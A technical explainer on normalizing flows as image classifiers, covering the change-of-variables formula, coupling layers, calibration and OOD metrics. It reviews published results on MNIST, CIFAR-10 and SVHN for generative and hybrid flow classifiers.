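# Normalizing flows as classifiers: accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection

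## How a normalizing flow classifies an image and how its answers are scored

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that computes an exact probability density for every input. Researchers use flows mostly to model data such as photographs and to generate new examples, but a flow can also classify. For example, it can compute one density for a picture as a cat and another for the same picture as a dog. Bayes' rule then turns the two densities into a probability that the picture shows a cat. The same network also gives the picture's density under the training data as a whole, which ordinary image classifiers don't provide. A low density might indicate that the picture is unlike anything in the training set.

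Kobyzev, Prince and Brubaker (2019), in *Normalizing Flows*, trace the framework to work from 2010 and 2013 and credit two 2015 papers with making it popular. From about 2019, researchers tested deep flows as image classifiers. They measured how much less accurate a flow classifier is than an ordinary one, whether its predicted probabilities match its rate of correct answers, and whether its density can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

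### Density and the change of variables

A density is probability per unit of space. If the density of adult heights at 170 cm is 0.05 per centimetre, then about 5% of people fall in a one-centimetre band around that height. The same density is 5 per metre, so a density can exceed 1 and its value depends on the units. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, 3,072 in all, so it is one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Its density is probability per unit of volume in that space. Pixel values are whole numbers, so researchers usually add a little random noise to each one before fitting a density.

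Nobody can write down the density of photographs directly. A flow takes a detour. Its network f maps the image x to a latent code z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions, and training shapes f so that the codes follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula carries the known density of z back to x:

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) × |det J(x)|

J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs of f with respect to its inputs. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f enlarges or shrinks a tiny volume around x. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain the factor by the fact that a small neighbourhood must hold the same probability before and after the mapping. If f spreads the neighbourhood of x over a larger region, the density at x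 must be higher than the density at z by the same ratio. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

The last term is the log-determinant. Training adjusts f to raise the average of log p(x) over the training images. Without the log-determinant, f could maximize this average by squeezing every image into one spot at the peak of the Gaussian. The log-determinant falls without limit as f squeezes space, and this outweighs the gain from moving the images closer to the peak.

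### Why the log-determinant is cheap

For a general matrix with D rows, the cost of a determinant grows with the cube of D. With D = 3,072 that is roughly 29 billion operations for one image, and training needs the value again and again. Practical flows therefore use layers with a Jacobian of a special shape. The best known is the affine coupling layer of Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*. It splits its input into two parts, copies one part, and scales and shifts the other:

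y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ × exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are ordinary neural networks that read x₁ and output one scale and one shift for each coordinate of x₂. The Jacobian of this layer has four blocks. The block for y₁ against x₁ is the identity, because the layer copies x₁. The block for y₁ against x₂ is zero, because y₁ doesn't depend on x₂. The block for y₂ against x₂ is diagonal, with the values exp(s) along the diagonal, because each coordinate of y₂ depends on only its own coordinate of x₂. The block for y₂ against x₁ holds the derivatives of s and t, which can be complicated but don't affect the determinant, because the matrix is triangular and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal. The log-determinant of the layer is therefore the sum of the outputs of s, which the network has already computed. For a 32×32 colour image split in half, this is a sum of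 1,536 numbers.

The layer is as easy to invert as to apply. Since y₁ equals x₁, one can recompute s and t from the output, subtract the shift and divide by the scale. For example, if x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, s(1) = 0.5 and t(1) = −1, then y₂ = 2 × e^0.5 − 1 ≈ 2 × 1.65 − 1 = 2.30, and the log-determinant is 0.5. The inverse is (2.30 + 1) × e^−0.5 ≈ 3.30 × 0.61 ≈ 2, which recovers x₂. Inverting the layer never requires inverting s or t, so Dinh and colleagues could make them deep convolutional networks.

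*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes a coupling layer as giving up full mixing within one layer in exchange for an exact inverse and an easily computed determinant. Each layer leaves half of the input unchanged, so a flow stacks many layers and alternates which half changes. Real NVP alternates first over a checkerboard of pixels and later over halves of the feature channels. The determinants of stacked layers multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total computation grows only in proportion to the number of layers times the number of dimensions.

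Because a normalizing flow must be invertible, its latent code must have as many dimensions as the image. The flow also cannot use operations that discard information, such as max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. Ordinary image classifiers rely on such operations.

### Three ways to get a class from an image

A softmax classifier models only the class posterior p(y|x), the probability of each class y given the image x. The network produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the results are positive and add up to 1. Training increases the probability assigned to the correct label, and the network can ignore anything in the image that does not help to predict it.

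A generative classifier works in the other direction. It models p(x|y), the density of images within each class, and obtains the posterior by Bayes' rule. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Normalizing Flows*, give the version that most flow classifiers use. All classes share one flow f, and each class k has its own Gaussian N in latent space, with mean μₖ. The density of an image under class k is the density of its latent code under that Gaussian, times the usual volume factor:

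p(x|k) = N(f(x); μₖ) × |det J(x)|

The hybrid model falls between these two. It combines a density p(x) for the image with a discriminative classifier that uses the same features. The flow in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses a single Gaussian for the latent codes of all classes and a linear classifier that takes the latent code as input. One pass through the network gives both p(x) and p(y|x).

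For the generative classifier, the two outputs come apart in the algebra. Write πₖ for the prior probability of class k. Bayes' rule divides πₖ p(x|k) by the sum of the same product over all classes. Every one of those products contains the factor |det J(x)|, and that factor depends on the image and the shared flow but not on the class. It therefore cancels:

p(k|x) = πₖ N(f(x); μₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(f(x); μⱼ)

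The density of the image keeps the factor:

p(x) = |det J(x)| × Σⱼ πⱼ N(f(x); μⱼ)

The posterior depends only on where the latent code lies relative to the class means, while the density also depends on how the flow stretches space at that point. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) explain the practical benefit of the class densities. Softmax outputs must add up to 1 whatever the input, but class densities need not, so they can separate an image that fits two classes equally well from one that fits neither.

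If every Gaussian has unit variance in all directions, the squared length of z cancels as well, leaving a softmax over the scores μₖ·z − ½|μₖ|² + log πₖ, which are linear in z. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* that this is a naive Bayes classifier in latent space, which treats the coordinates of z as independent within each class. It also has the same form as the linear classifier on top of a hybrid model. The two designs differ in the density they assume for z (several Gaussians or one) and in their training objective, and these two choices must account for most of the differences in their measured results.

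In theory, the invertible map itself does not reduce accuracy. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* that the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach on a given distribution, stays the same under an invertible map of the inputs. The proof uses the same cancellation, since the volume factor drops out of every ratio of class densities. If a flow classifier does badly, then, it is because the network and its Gaussians fit the classes poorly, not because the map destroyed information.

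The log-determinants cancel only when all classes share the same flow. Some designs, including a version of Real NVP, feed the class label into the coupling layers. Each class then has its own f and its own Jacobian, so classification with Bayes' rule must include the log-determinants.

### A flow on a single number

A simple example has one input, a positive number x, and the flow z = ln x. The derivative of ln x is 1/x, so the volume factor is 1/x and the log-determinant is −ln x. Each class has a latent Gaussian with variance 1, and the mean is 0 for class A and 2 for class B. The two classes are equally common.

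At x = 1, the latent code is 0 and the volume factor is 1. Class A's Gaussian has density 0.399 at this point, which is its mean, and class B's has density 0.054, two standard deviations from its mean. The posterior probability of A is 0.399 / (0.399 + 0.054) = 0.88. At x = e, about 2.72, the latent code is 1, halfway between the means, so the posterior is 0.5.

| x | z = ln x | Log-determinant | Density under A | Density under B | Posterior of A | p(x) |
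|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3 | 3 | 0.089 | 0.00003 | 0.9997 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.88 | 0.226 |
| 2.72 | 1 | −1 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.5 | 0.089 |
| 148 | 5 | −5 | 0.00000001 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.000015 |

In the last row, the classifier gives class B a probability of 99.97%, even though the input lies three standard deviations beyond the mean of B and its density is about 15,000 times lower than at x = 1. A user could tell from the low density that something may be wrong, but not from the posterior alone.

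The first row shows why that hint can be unreliable. In latent space, the density of the mixture of the two Gaussians is about 109 times lower at z = −3 than at z = 1. But the logarithm stretches small numbers so strongly that, measured in x, the density at 0.05 is still half the density at 2.72. Whether an input counts as strange can therefore depend a great deal on the coordinates used to measure density, although the posterior is the same in both.

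### What theory predicted about accuracy

The classic comparison of generative and discriminative classifiers is Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), which pairs naive Bayes with its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression, which draws the same kind of linear boundary. With unlimited data, logistic regression's error is never higher than that of naive Bayes. But with n features, naive Bayes can get close to its own best error with on the order of log n training examples, while logistic regression needs on the order of n. Naive Bayes should therefore do better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones. Tests on 15 datasets mostly followed that pattern, and the exceptions were mainly very small datasets on which logistic regression never caught up. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023)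 extends the proof to many classes and finds that naive Bayes also converges faster on features from pretrained vision networks. Naive Bayes converges this quickly because it assumes that features are independent within each class, and a generative classifier that has to estimate a full covariance matrix loses this advantage. Neither proof covers flows, which learn their features and class densities together, so it is reasonable to expect the same trade-off in flow classifiers, but this has to be tested by experiment.

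### How researchers score the outputs

Accuracy is the share of correct answers and depends only on the top class. The other scores measure the density, the probabilities and how well the model detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data.

Bits per dimension measures the density model. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of p(x), divided by the number of dimensions and averaged over test images, and lower is better. A model that gave all 256 values of every pixel the same probability would score 8. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, Real NVP scored 3.49, or about 10,700 bits per image. PixelRNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, scored 3.00 in the same comparison. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, the difference is about 1,500 bits. Density depends on units, so scores can be compared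 only if they use the same pixel scale. Dividing all pixel values by 256 would lower the score by exactly 8 without any change to the model.

Negative log-likelihood is the same idea without the division by dimensions, and researchers apply it to labels as well as images. For a label it is −ln p(y|x), where y is the correct class. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.88 scores 0.13, one that gives it 0.12 scores 2.12, and a uniform guess among ten classes scores 2.30. Predicting the true class probabilities gives the lowest expected score, so the measure penalises overconfidence and underconfidence as well as wrong answers. The penalty has no upper limit, so a single confident mistake can dominate the average.

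A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The paper showed that modern softmax classifiers often fail this test. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, was on average much more confident than it was accurate. That result is a large part of why people hoped for better probabilities from generative models. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 are correct, an accuracy of 0.8. Another has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.6, and 24 are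 correct, an accuracy of 0.6. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful, since one that gave every class 10% on a balanced ten-class test would have an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%.

Predictive entropy, −Σ p ln p over the classes, measures how spread out the class posterior is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. Researchers hope for high entropy on OOD inputs, since a classifier has no basis for a firm answer there. Less accurate models tend to have higher entropy on all inputs, so Ardizzone and colleagues report the average entropy on OOD images minus the average on ordinary test images. Averages of 0.9 and 0.5, for example, would give a score of 0.4. In the one-number example above, entropy fails to flag the unfamiliar input x = 148. It is only 0.003 there, compared with 0.69 at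 the familiar input x = 2.72.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, scores an OOD detector without fixing a threshold for flagging inputs. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random familiar one. If three familiar images get strangeness scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD images get 3 and 5, the OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. Each AUROC applies to a particular pair of datasets. Far OOD inputs, which look nothing like the training data, are usually easier to detect than near ones, which resemble it, and an average over several test sets can hide a failure on one of them. A score below 50% means that the detector ranks the unfamiliar inputs as more normal than the familiar ones. This can happen when raw likelihood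 is the detector, because density models often give OOD images a higher likelihood than their own training data, as Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*.

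## A flow trained by maximum likelihood on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The most direct way to build a flow classifier is to train the flow by maximum likelihood on labelled images and then apply Bayes' rule. Fetaya and colleagues (ICLR 2020) tried this on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and on the photographs of CIFAR-10. Every version of their flow classified at least 96.9% of the digits correctly, but the plain maximum-likelihood version classified only 56.8% of the photographs correctly. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.42% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary softmax network.

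### How little the label counts

The negative log-likelihood of an image x together with its label y is a sum of two terms:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The first term measures how well the model describes the image, and the second measures how well it predicts the label. A perfect model would minimise both, but a real flow has limited capacity, and training adjusts its parameters in whatever direction lowers the sum most.

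The label term is much smaller than the image term. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes gives a label loss of 3.32 bits (2.30 nats), or about 0.001 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 dimensions. The image term is about 3.5 bits per dimension, or roughly 10,750 bits per image. A flow that learned nothing about the labels would have a loss only 0.03% higher than one that predicted them perfectly. Reducing the image term by 0.1% lowers the loss about three times as much as learning to predict the labels perfectly.

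In *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017), Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray trained several flows with and without the class label and compared the log-likelihood of the test images. On CIFAR-10, one flow improved from 2,936 to 2,983 nats with the label, and another got worse, from 2,568 to 2,475, with error bars of about 26 nats. On MNIST, the four flows that map to a plain Gaussian all got slightly worse with the label, by less than 4 nats. The label can share at most 2.3 nats of information with the image, so the larger changes, in both directions, must come from how well each network happened to fit the pixels.

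*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) makes a related argument about samples. If a good image model is mixed with white noise so that 99% of its samples are noise, the log-likelihood of a real image falls by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, while the difference between two competing models on CIFAR-10 can be thousands of nats. Average likelihood is therefore a poor guide to what a model generates. The paper also shows that this defect hardly affects classification, because a real image is so much more likely under the good component than under the noise that the good component determines the class posterior almost alone. A defect harms classification when it changes the density of the same image under one class relative to another, and a change of a few nats is enough.

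### Three ways of training the same flow

Fetaya and colleagues used a version of Glow (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018), a flow that stacks affine coupling layers and mixes the channels between them with a learned invertible matrix. Both models had four levels, with 16 blocks per level for CIFAR-10 and 12 for MNIST. The latent space had one Gaussian per class. Because a flow can't add dimensions, the researchers doubled the number of input channels with random noise to widen the network, which had raised accuracy in earlier invertible networks. Because of this padding, the likelihoods are very close to those in other papers but not exactly comparable.

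They trained this flow in three ways. The base scheme is plain maximum likelihood. The reweighted scheme divides the image term by the number of dimensions D and adds the label term at full weight:

loss = −log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

On CIFAR-10, the first term of this loss is then about 2.4 nats and the second is 2.3 nats for a uniform guess, so the two are of similar size.

The split-prior scheme divides the flow's output z into a small part, z_s, for the label and a large part, z_n, for everything else. The coordinates in z_s serve as the logits of a softmax classifier, and their Gaussian for class k is centered on the one-hot vector for k. The Gaussian for z_n depends on both the label and z_s. With this split, the coordinates that carry the class no longer have to be independent within each class, and the researchers can increase the weight of the label loss on those few coordinates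 without disturbing the rest.

| Training scheme | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split prior | 84.0% | 3.53 |

On MNIST, accuracy ranged from 96.9% to 99.3% across the schemes.

The base model fits CIFAR-10 images about as well as Real NVP, which scored 3.49 bits per dimension, so its poor accuracy doesn't come from a badly trained density. Either remedy adds more than 26 percentage points of accuracy but raises the bits per dimension by 0.06 or 0.07. Over a whole image that is around 200 bits, some 60 times the 3.3 bits that a uniform guess loses on the label. The loss in density far outweighs any gain on the label, so plain maximum likelihood training doesn't lead to this trade-off. Even the most accurate of the three models makes more than three times as many errors as the softmax network. The information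 bottleneck objective of Ardizzone and colleagues is a later attempt to balance the image and label terms more deliberately.

Changing the density model doesn't remove the problem. Fetaya and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, with one component per class. Without reweighting, it reached 3.05 bits per dimension, much better than the flow, but its accuracy was 25.48%, worse than the flow's. With a heavy weight on the label term, accuracy rose to 85.78% and the density score worsened to 3.34 bits per dimension.

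They tried several other fixes that had little or no effect. Because a Gaussian penalizes confident mistakes so heavily, training might push the classes together to avoid them. They therefore tried distributions that penalize outliers less, such as the Laplace and the Cauchy, but these made no significant difference. They also smoothed the labels, so that each image belongs to the wrong cluster with a small probability, which caps the penalty for a confident error. Adding adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the flow's samples from real images, was very unstable.

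Other groups have found the same weakness. When Kingma and Dhariwal generated images of a chosen class with *Glow*, they added a classification loss with a weight of 0.01. In *Flowing Backwards*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of TARFlow, a much stronger flow built from Transformer layers, on 64-by-64 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. After a million steps of training on the likelihood of images given their labels, its accuracy was 39.97%. The accuracy of a version for larger images, which works on compressed images, fell from 45.97% after 400,000 steps to 40.22% after a million, although the quality of its generated images improved. Chen and colleagues classified each image by starting from an even blend of the classes and picking the class toward which the likelihood rose fastest. Full Bayes classification, which compares all 1,000 class densities, might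 give somewhat different figures. But when they also trained the 64-by-64 flow to match the features of a pretrained vision network, its accuracy by the same method was 57.02%, so the architecture can evidently hold more class information than it learns from likelihood training alone.

### Why a wrong label does not look like an outlier

One might still hope that class densities would expose a mismatch between an image and its label. If someone files a photograph of a dog under "cat", its density under the cat class should be so low that the pair stands out. Fetaya and colleagues explain why it doesn't. When the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

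log p(x|dog) − log p(x|cat) = log p(dog|x) − log p(cat|x)

The gap between the two log-densities equals the gap between the two log-probabilities, so a classifier that makes "dog" a million times more probable than "cat" needs a gap of only ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats. The paper puts the gap at about 6, which fits base-10 logarithms, and its conclusion holds with either figure. A wider gap would barely improve the training objective, because the label loss is already about a millionth of a nat.

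The log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs differ from one another by far more than this shift of 14 nats. For their detection experiments, the researchers flagged any CIFAR-10 image that scored worse than 4.0 bits per dimension, and 21.4% of the real test images did. The average is about 3.5, so roughly a fifth of the test images have log-likelihoods about 1,000 nats or more below average. A dog in front of a plain wall, labelled "cat", can easily have a higher density than a real cat in long grass. An accurate class posterior would detect the wrong label, and the density would add nothing to it.

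Fetaya and colleagues prove that even a near-perfect density model can't rule out such failures, using a constructed example in many dimensions. There are two equally common classes. Class 0 lies almost entirely in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, with a small fraction, say one in 10,000, inside the ball. Class 1 lies in a distant shell, with a much smaller fraction, say one in 100 million, inside the same ball. A point inside the ball is therefore 10,000 times as likely to be class 0 as class 1. Suppose a model is exactly right about class 1 but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and its thin shell together. In high dimensions nearly all the volume of a ball is close to its surface, so with 3,072 dimensions and a shell 0.01 thick, the model puts only about one part in 19 trillion of class 0 inside the ball. There it wrongly favours class 1 by about 190,000 to 1. The model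 is still almost perfect as a density, because its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, the standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is below 0.004 nats in both directions. Nearly half of all samples are class 0 points in the thin shell, and moving any of them inward by at most 0.01 produces a confident error. The density at the new point is at least as high as the median, so no density threshold would catch the change. The example is artificial and does not show that trained flows fail in this way.

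### Blending two images

To see how a trained flow behaves between classes, Fetaya and colleagues took pairs of images from different classes and blended them pixel by pixel, from 100% of one image to 100% of the other. A half-and-half blend of a ship and a horse shows both pictures faintly, one on top of the other. Such an image would not appear in the training data, so a good density model should give it a low likelihood. They tested 1,487 pairs from MNIST and 1,179 from CIFAR-10, with 100 blends per pair. The detection threshold was 1.4 bits per dimension for MNIST, which every real test digit passed, and 4.0 for CIFAR-10, as before.

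On MNIST, the likelihood dropped as hoped when a blend moved away from the real digits, and the probabilities of both classes fell quickly. Only 0.5% of the paths stayed on the accepted side of the threshold throughout. On CIFAR-10, the threshold rejected about a fifth of the real photographs but none of the blends. The likelihood was slightly higher on average between the two photographs than at the ends, and the class probabilities changed smoothly from one class to the other.

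Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the flow "mashes" the classes together, so that one can move from one class's Gaussian to another's without crossing a region of low density. They use this to explain why the boundary attack succeeded on CIFAR-10 and failed on MNIST. The attack starts from an image of a different class and moves it step by step toward the image under attack while keeping the wrong label. If no region of low density separates the classes, a density threshold can't stop it.

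Part of the effect may come more from smoothness than from classes. Averaging two unrelated photographs halves the variance of their pixel values and washes out fine detail, and flows tend to give smooth images a high density. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found this for Glow on CIFAR-10 in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. This tendency is one proposed reason for the likelihood paradox.

Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the test and got the opposite result. They blended 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images and scored them with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images step by step and can also compute their likelihood. The blends were less likely than either of the real images they were made from, so not every density model fails this test on CIFAR-10. This doesn't establish that diffusion models have a trustworthy density in general, since *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*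 (2024) reports that they give the highest likelihood to blurry images.

In the repeat, Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier gave low likelihood to blends, yet it misclassified all 216 images they attacked with small perturbations of standard size. They concluded that high likelihood between the classes can't be what makes a generative classifier fragile. It may still explain why the boundary attack succeeded on the flow, but removing it is not enough to make a classifier robust.

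### Digits on photographic backgrounds

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways, and the comparison so far doesn't show which of them matters. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the important difference is the amount of detail unrelated to the class. Once someone knows that an MNIST image shows a 3, most of its pixels are easy to predict, and the average of all the training 3s is a good guess. Knowing that a CIFAR-10 image shows a cat leaves almost everything else unknown, including where the cat is, how it sits and what is behind it. Nearly all of the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image depends on that remaining detail.

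To test the idea, they built a dataset that is as easy to classify as MNIST and as hard to model as CIFAR-10. They replaced the black background of each MNIST digit with a random CIFAR-10 photograph, shrunk and converted to grey. The digit occupies the same pixels, so a classifier can use the same evidence as before, and the image has as many dimensions as the original. In two further versions, they blurred the photographs by different amounts, which removes fine detail and makes the backgrounds easier to predict. They trained all the flows with the reweighted objective.

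| Dataset | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on strongly blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on sharp photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the flow needed about four times as many bits to encode each image. Over an image's 1,024 dimensions, the sharp backgrounds add about 3,600 bits to the roughly 1,100 that a plain digit needs, and none of the added bits helps to identify the digit. The sharp version even needs more bits per dimension than CIFAR-10, though this comparison is a little unfair because the three colour channels of a photograph are very similar, which lowers the average per dimension.

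The flow that classified 98% of these digits correctly failed the blending test in the same way as the CIFAR-10 flow, with blends of two images scoring as well as real ones. Because it failed despite its high accuracy, the CIFAR-10 flow's failure can't be explained by an inability to tell the classes apart. The number of dimensions can't be the cause either, because plain MNIST has just as many and the flow passed the test there. The remaining explanation is the background detail, which dominates the likelihood and hides any change in density that the digits produce. All these flows were trained with the reweighted objective, so the 98% accuracy doesn't show how well plain maximum likelihood would have classified the same images. The label accounts for only 3.3 bits out of about 4,700, so the imbalance that made the base scheme fail on CIFAR-10 would apply here too.

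## A flow with a linear classifier on top, tested on digits and house numbers

Fetaya and colleagues had to give the label extra weight before their generative classifier learned the classes of CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues had dealt with the same imbalance slightly earlier in their hybrid model, the deep invertible generalized linear model (DIGLM, ICML 2019). A generalized linear model predicts an output by passing a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed function. In the DIGLM, those inputs are the latent code z of a Glow flow. For classification, each class k has a learned weight vector βₖ, and a softmax over the scores βₖ·z gives the class posterior.

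Papamakarios and colleagues describe the linear model as the last layer of an ordinary classifier and the flow as all the layers before it. The standard Gaussian that all classes share then works as a regularizer that penalizes large features, because log p_Z(z) equals a constant minus half the squared length of z.

### The weight on the density

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the model worked better when they multiplied the density term by a constant λ:

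objective = log p(y|x) + λ log p(x)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary maximum likelihood, and setting λ = 0 trains a plain invertible classifier. The useful values of λ are far below 1 and depend on the number of dimensions D. An MNIST image (D = 784) has a negative log-likelihood of about 680 nats at 1.25 bits per dimension, and a house-number image (D = 3,072) has one of about 5,100 nats at 2.4 bits per dimension. A fixed λ of 0.01 would therefore give an image term of 7 nats on MNIST and 51 on house numbers. Writing λ as a multiple of 1/D, as in the reweighted scheme of Fetaya and colleagues, removes this dependence on image size.

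Nalisnick and colleagues give a second reason to keep λ small. The log-determinant rewards a flow for having large derivatives, which make the features change a lot when the image changes slightly. Classifier designers have long penalized large derivatives to make predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. Weighting the log-determinant by λ is equivalent to keeping the full reward and subtracting a penalty of weight 1 − λ, so lowering λ strengthens this penalty. Weighting the Gaussian term by λ is equivalent to using a Gaussian with variance 1/λ. At λ = 1/D on MNIST, its standard deviation is 28 instead of 1, so the classifier can spread the classes much farther apart.

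### Results on handwritten digits

The MNIST model had 16 Glow blocks, with dropout (randomly switching off features during training) between the flow and the linear layer. For unfamiliar inputs, Nalisnick and colleagues used NotMNIST, a set of letter images the same size as the MNIST digits. Label loss in the table is the negative log-likelihood of the label, in nats.

| λ | MNIST error | MNIST bits per dimension | MNIST label loss | NotMNIST bits per dimension | NotMNIST label loss | NotMNIST entropy |
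|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 81.80 | 0.082 | 87.74 | 29.27 | 0.130 |
| 0.01/D | 0.73% | 1.83 | 0.035 | 5.84 | 2.36 | 2.300 |
| 1/D | 2.22% | 1.26 | 0.081 | 6.13 | 2.30 | 2.300 |
| 10/D | 4.01% | 1.25 | 0.145 | 6.17 | 2.30 | 2.300 |

A very small weight on the density barely affects accuracy. The errors at λ = 0 and λ = 0.01/D correspond to 67 and 73 wrong digits out of 10,000, a difference that could easily be chance. Larger weights clearly reduce accuracy. Going from 1/D to 10/D nearly doubles the error and improves the density by only 0.01 bits per dimension, or about 8 bits per image. Even then, the density is well short of the 1.05 bits per dimension that Glow reaches on MNIST when it has no labels to predict.

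At λ = 0.01/D, the label loss on MNIST fell by more than half, but the error rate didn't fall. If mistakes account for most of the loss, the plain classifier typically gave the correct digit a probability of about 1 in 200,000 when it was wrong, and the hybrid about 1 in 120. A little density training therefore seems to have made the classifier less overconfident on MNIST, though Nalisnick and colleagues did not report calibration error.

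### The rejection rule

Nalisnick and colleagues use the density as a simple safeguard. For an unlabeled image x, they sum the joint density over all labels to get p(x) and compare it with a threshold τ. If p(x) is at least τ, the model outputs the linear classifier's probabilities. Otherwise, it outputs the class frequencies of the training set. They set τ to the lowest density of any training image minus an optional margin, which they left at zero in the MNIST test.

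This rule accepts every training image by construction, and it should accept nearly all test images from the same dataset. If the flow doesn't overfit, each of the 10,000 MNIST test digits has about a one in 60,000 chance of having a lower density than every training digit, so the rule will probably reject none of them.

The entropy of 2.300 on NotMNIST in the table describes the rule's fallback output, so it doesn't show that the classifier itself is uncertain about the letters, even though it is close to the maximum for ten classes (ln 10, or 2.303). The fallback is the set of digit frequencies in MNIST, which are not quite equal (the training set has 6,742 ones and 5,421 fives) and have an entropy of about 2.301. Rejecting practically every letter and returning these frequencies each time gives the reported figure. It also explains the label loss of 2.30, since a nearly uniform guess scores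 about 2.30 whatever the label is. The slightly higher loss of 2.36 at the smallest weight probably comes from a few letters that passed the threshold and then received confident wrong answers.

The result is still good evidence that the density separates these two datasets. At λ = 1/D the letters took 4.9 more bits per dimension to encode than the digits, or about 3,800 more bits per image. The plain classifier's densities for the two datasets overlapped heavily, as expected for a flow that never trained on density. Nalisnick and colleagues did not report the entropy of the hybrid's own classifier on letters with the rule switched off, so we can't tell from the table whether density training made p(y|x) any less confident on unfamiliar images.

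Both of the paper's OOD tests follow *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which averaged the probabilities of several separately trained networks. The entropy of the averaged predictions on letters rose with the number of networks, and it came entirely from each network's own uncertainty and the disagreement between networks. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. A density threshold can't give a graded answer like this, because it only accepts or rejects each input. An ensemble could also use a rejection rule if it had a density.

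### Results on house numbers

Nalisnick and colleagues then moved to SVHN, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs of house-number digits, and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. They used a larger flow of 24 Glow blocks, and their only data augmentation was shifting the training images by up to three pixels.

| λ | SVHN error | SVHN bits per dimension | SVHN label loss | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 label loss | CIFAR-10 entropy |
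|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 | 0.225 | 15.20 | 4.60 | 0.998 |
| 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 | 0.260 | 7.06 | 5.06 | 1.153 |
| 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 | 0.253 | 6.16 | 4.23 | 1.677 |
| 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 | 0.268 | 7.03 | 2.69 | 2.143 |

The trade-off has the same direction as on MNIST, but the hybrid's improvement in predicted probabilities did not carry over. All three hybrids have a worse label loss than the plain classifier on familiar images.

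Nalisnick and colleagues call the hybrid competitive with purely predictive models, based on a comparison with the same flow at λ = 0. An ordinary network is more accurate than even that flow, whose objective has no density term. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) reports an SVHN error of 2.3% for a Wide-ResNet, a standard convolutional classifier, or 3.4% without batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training.

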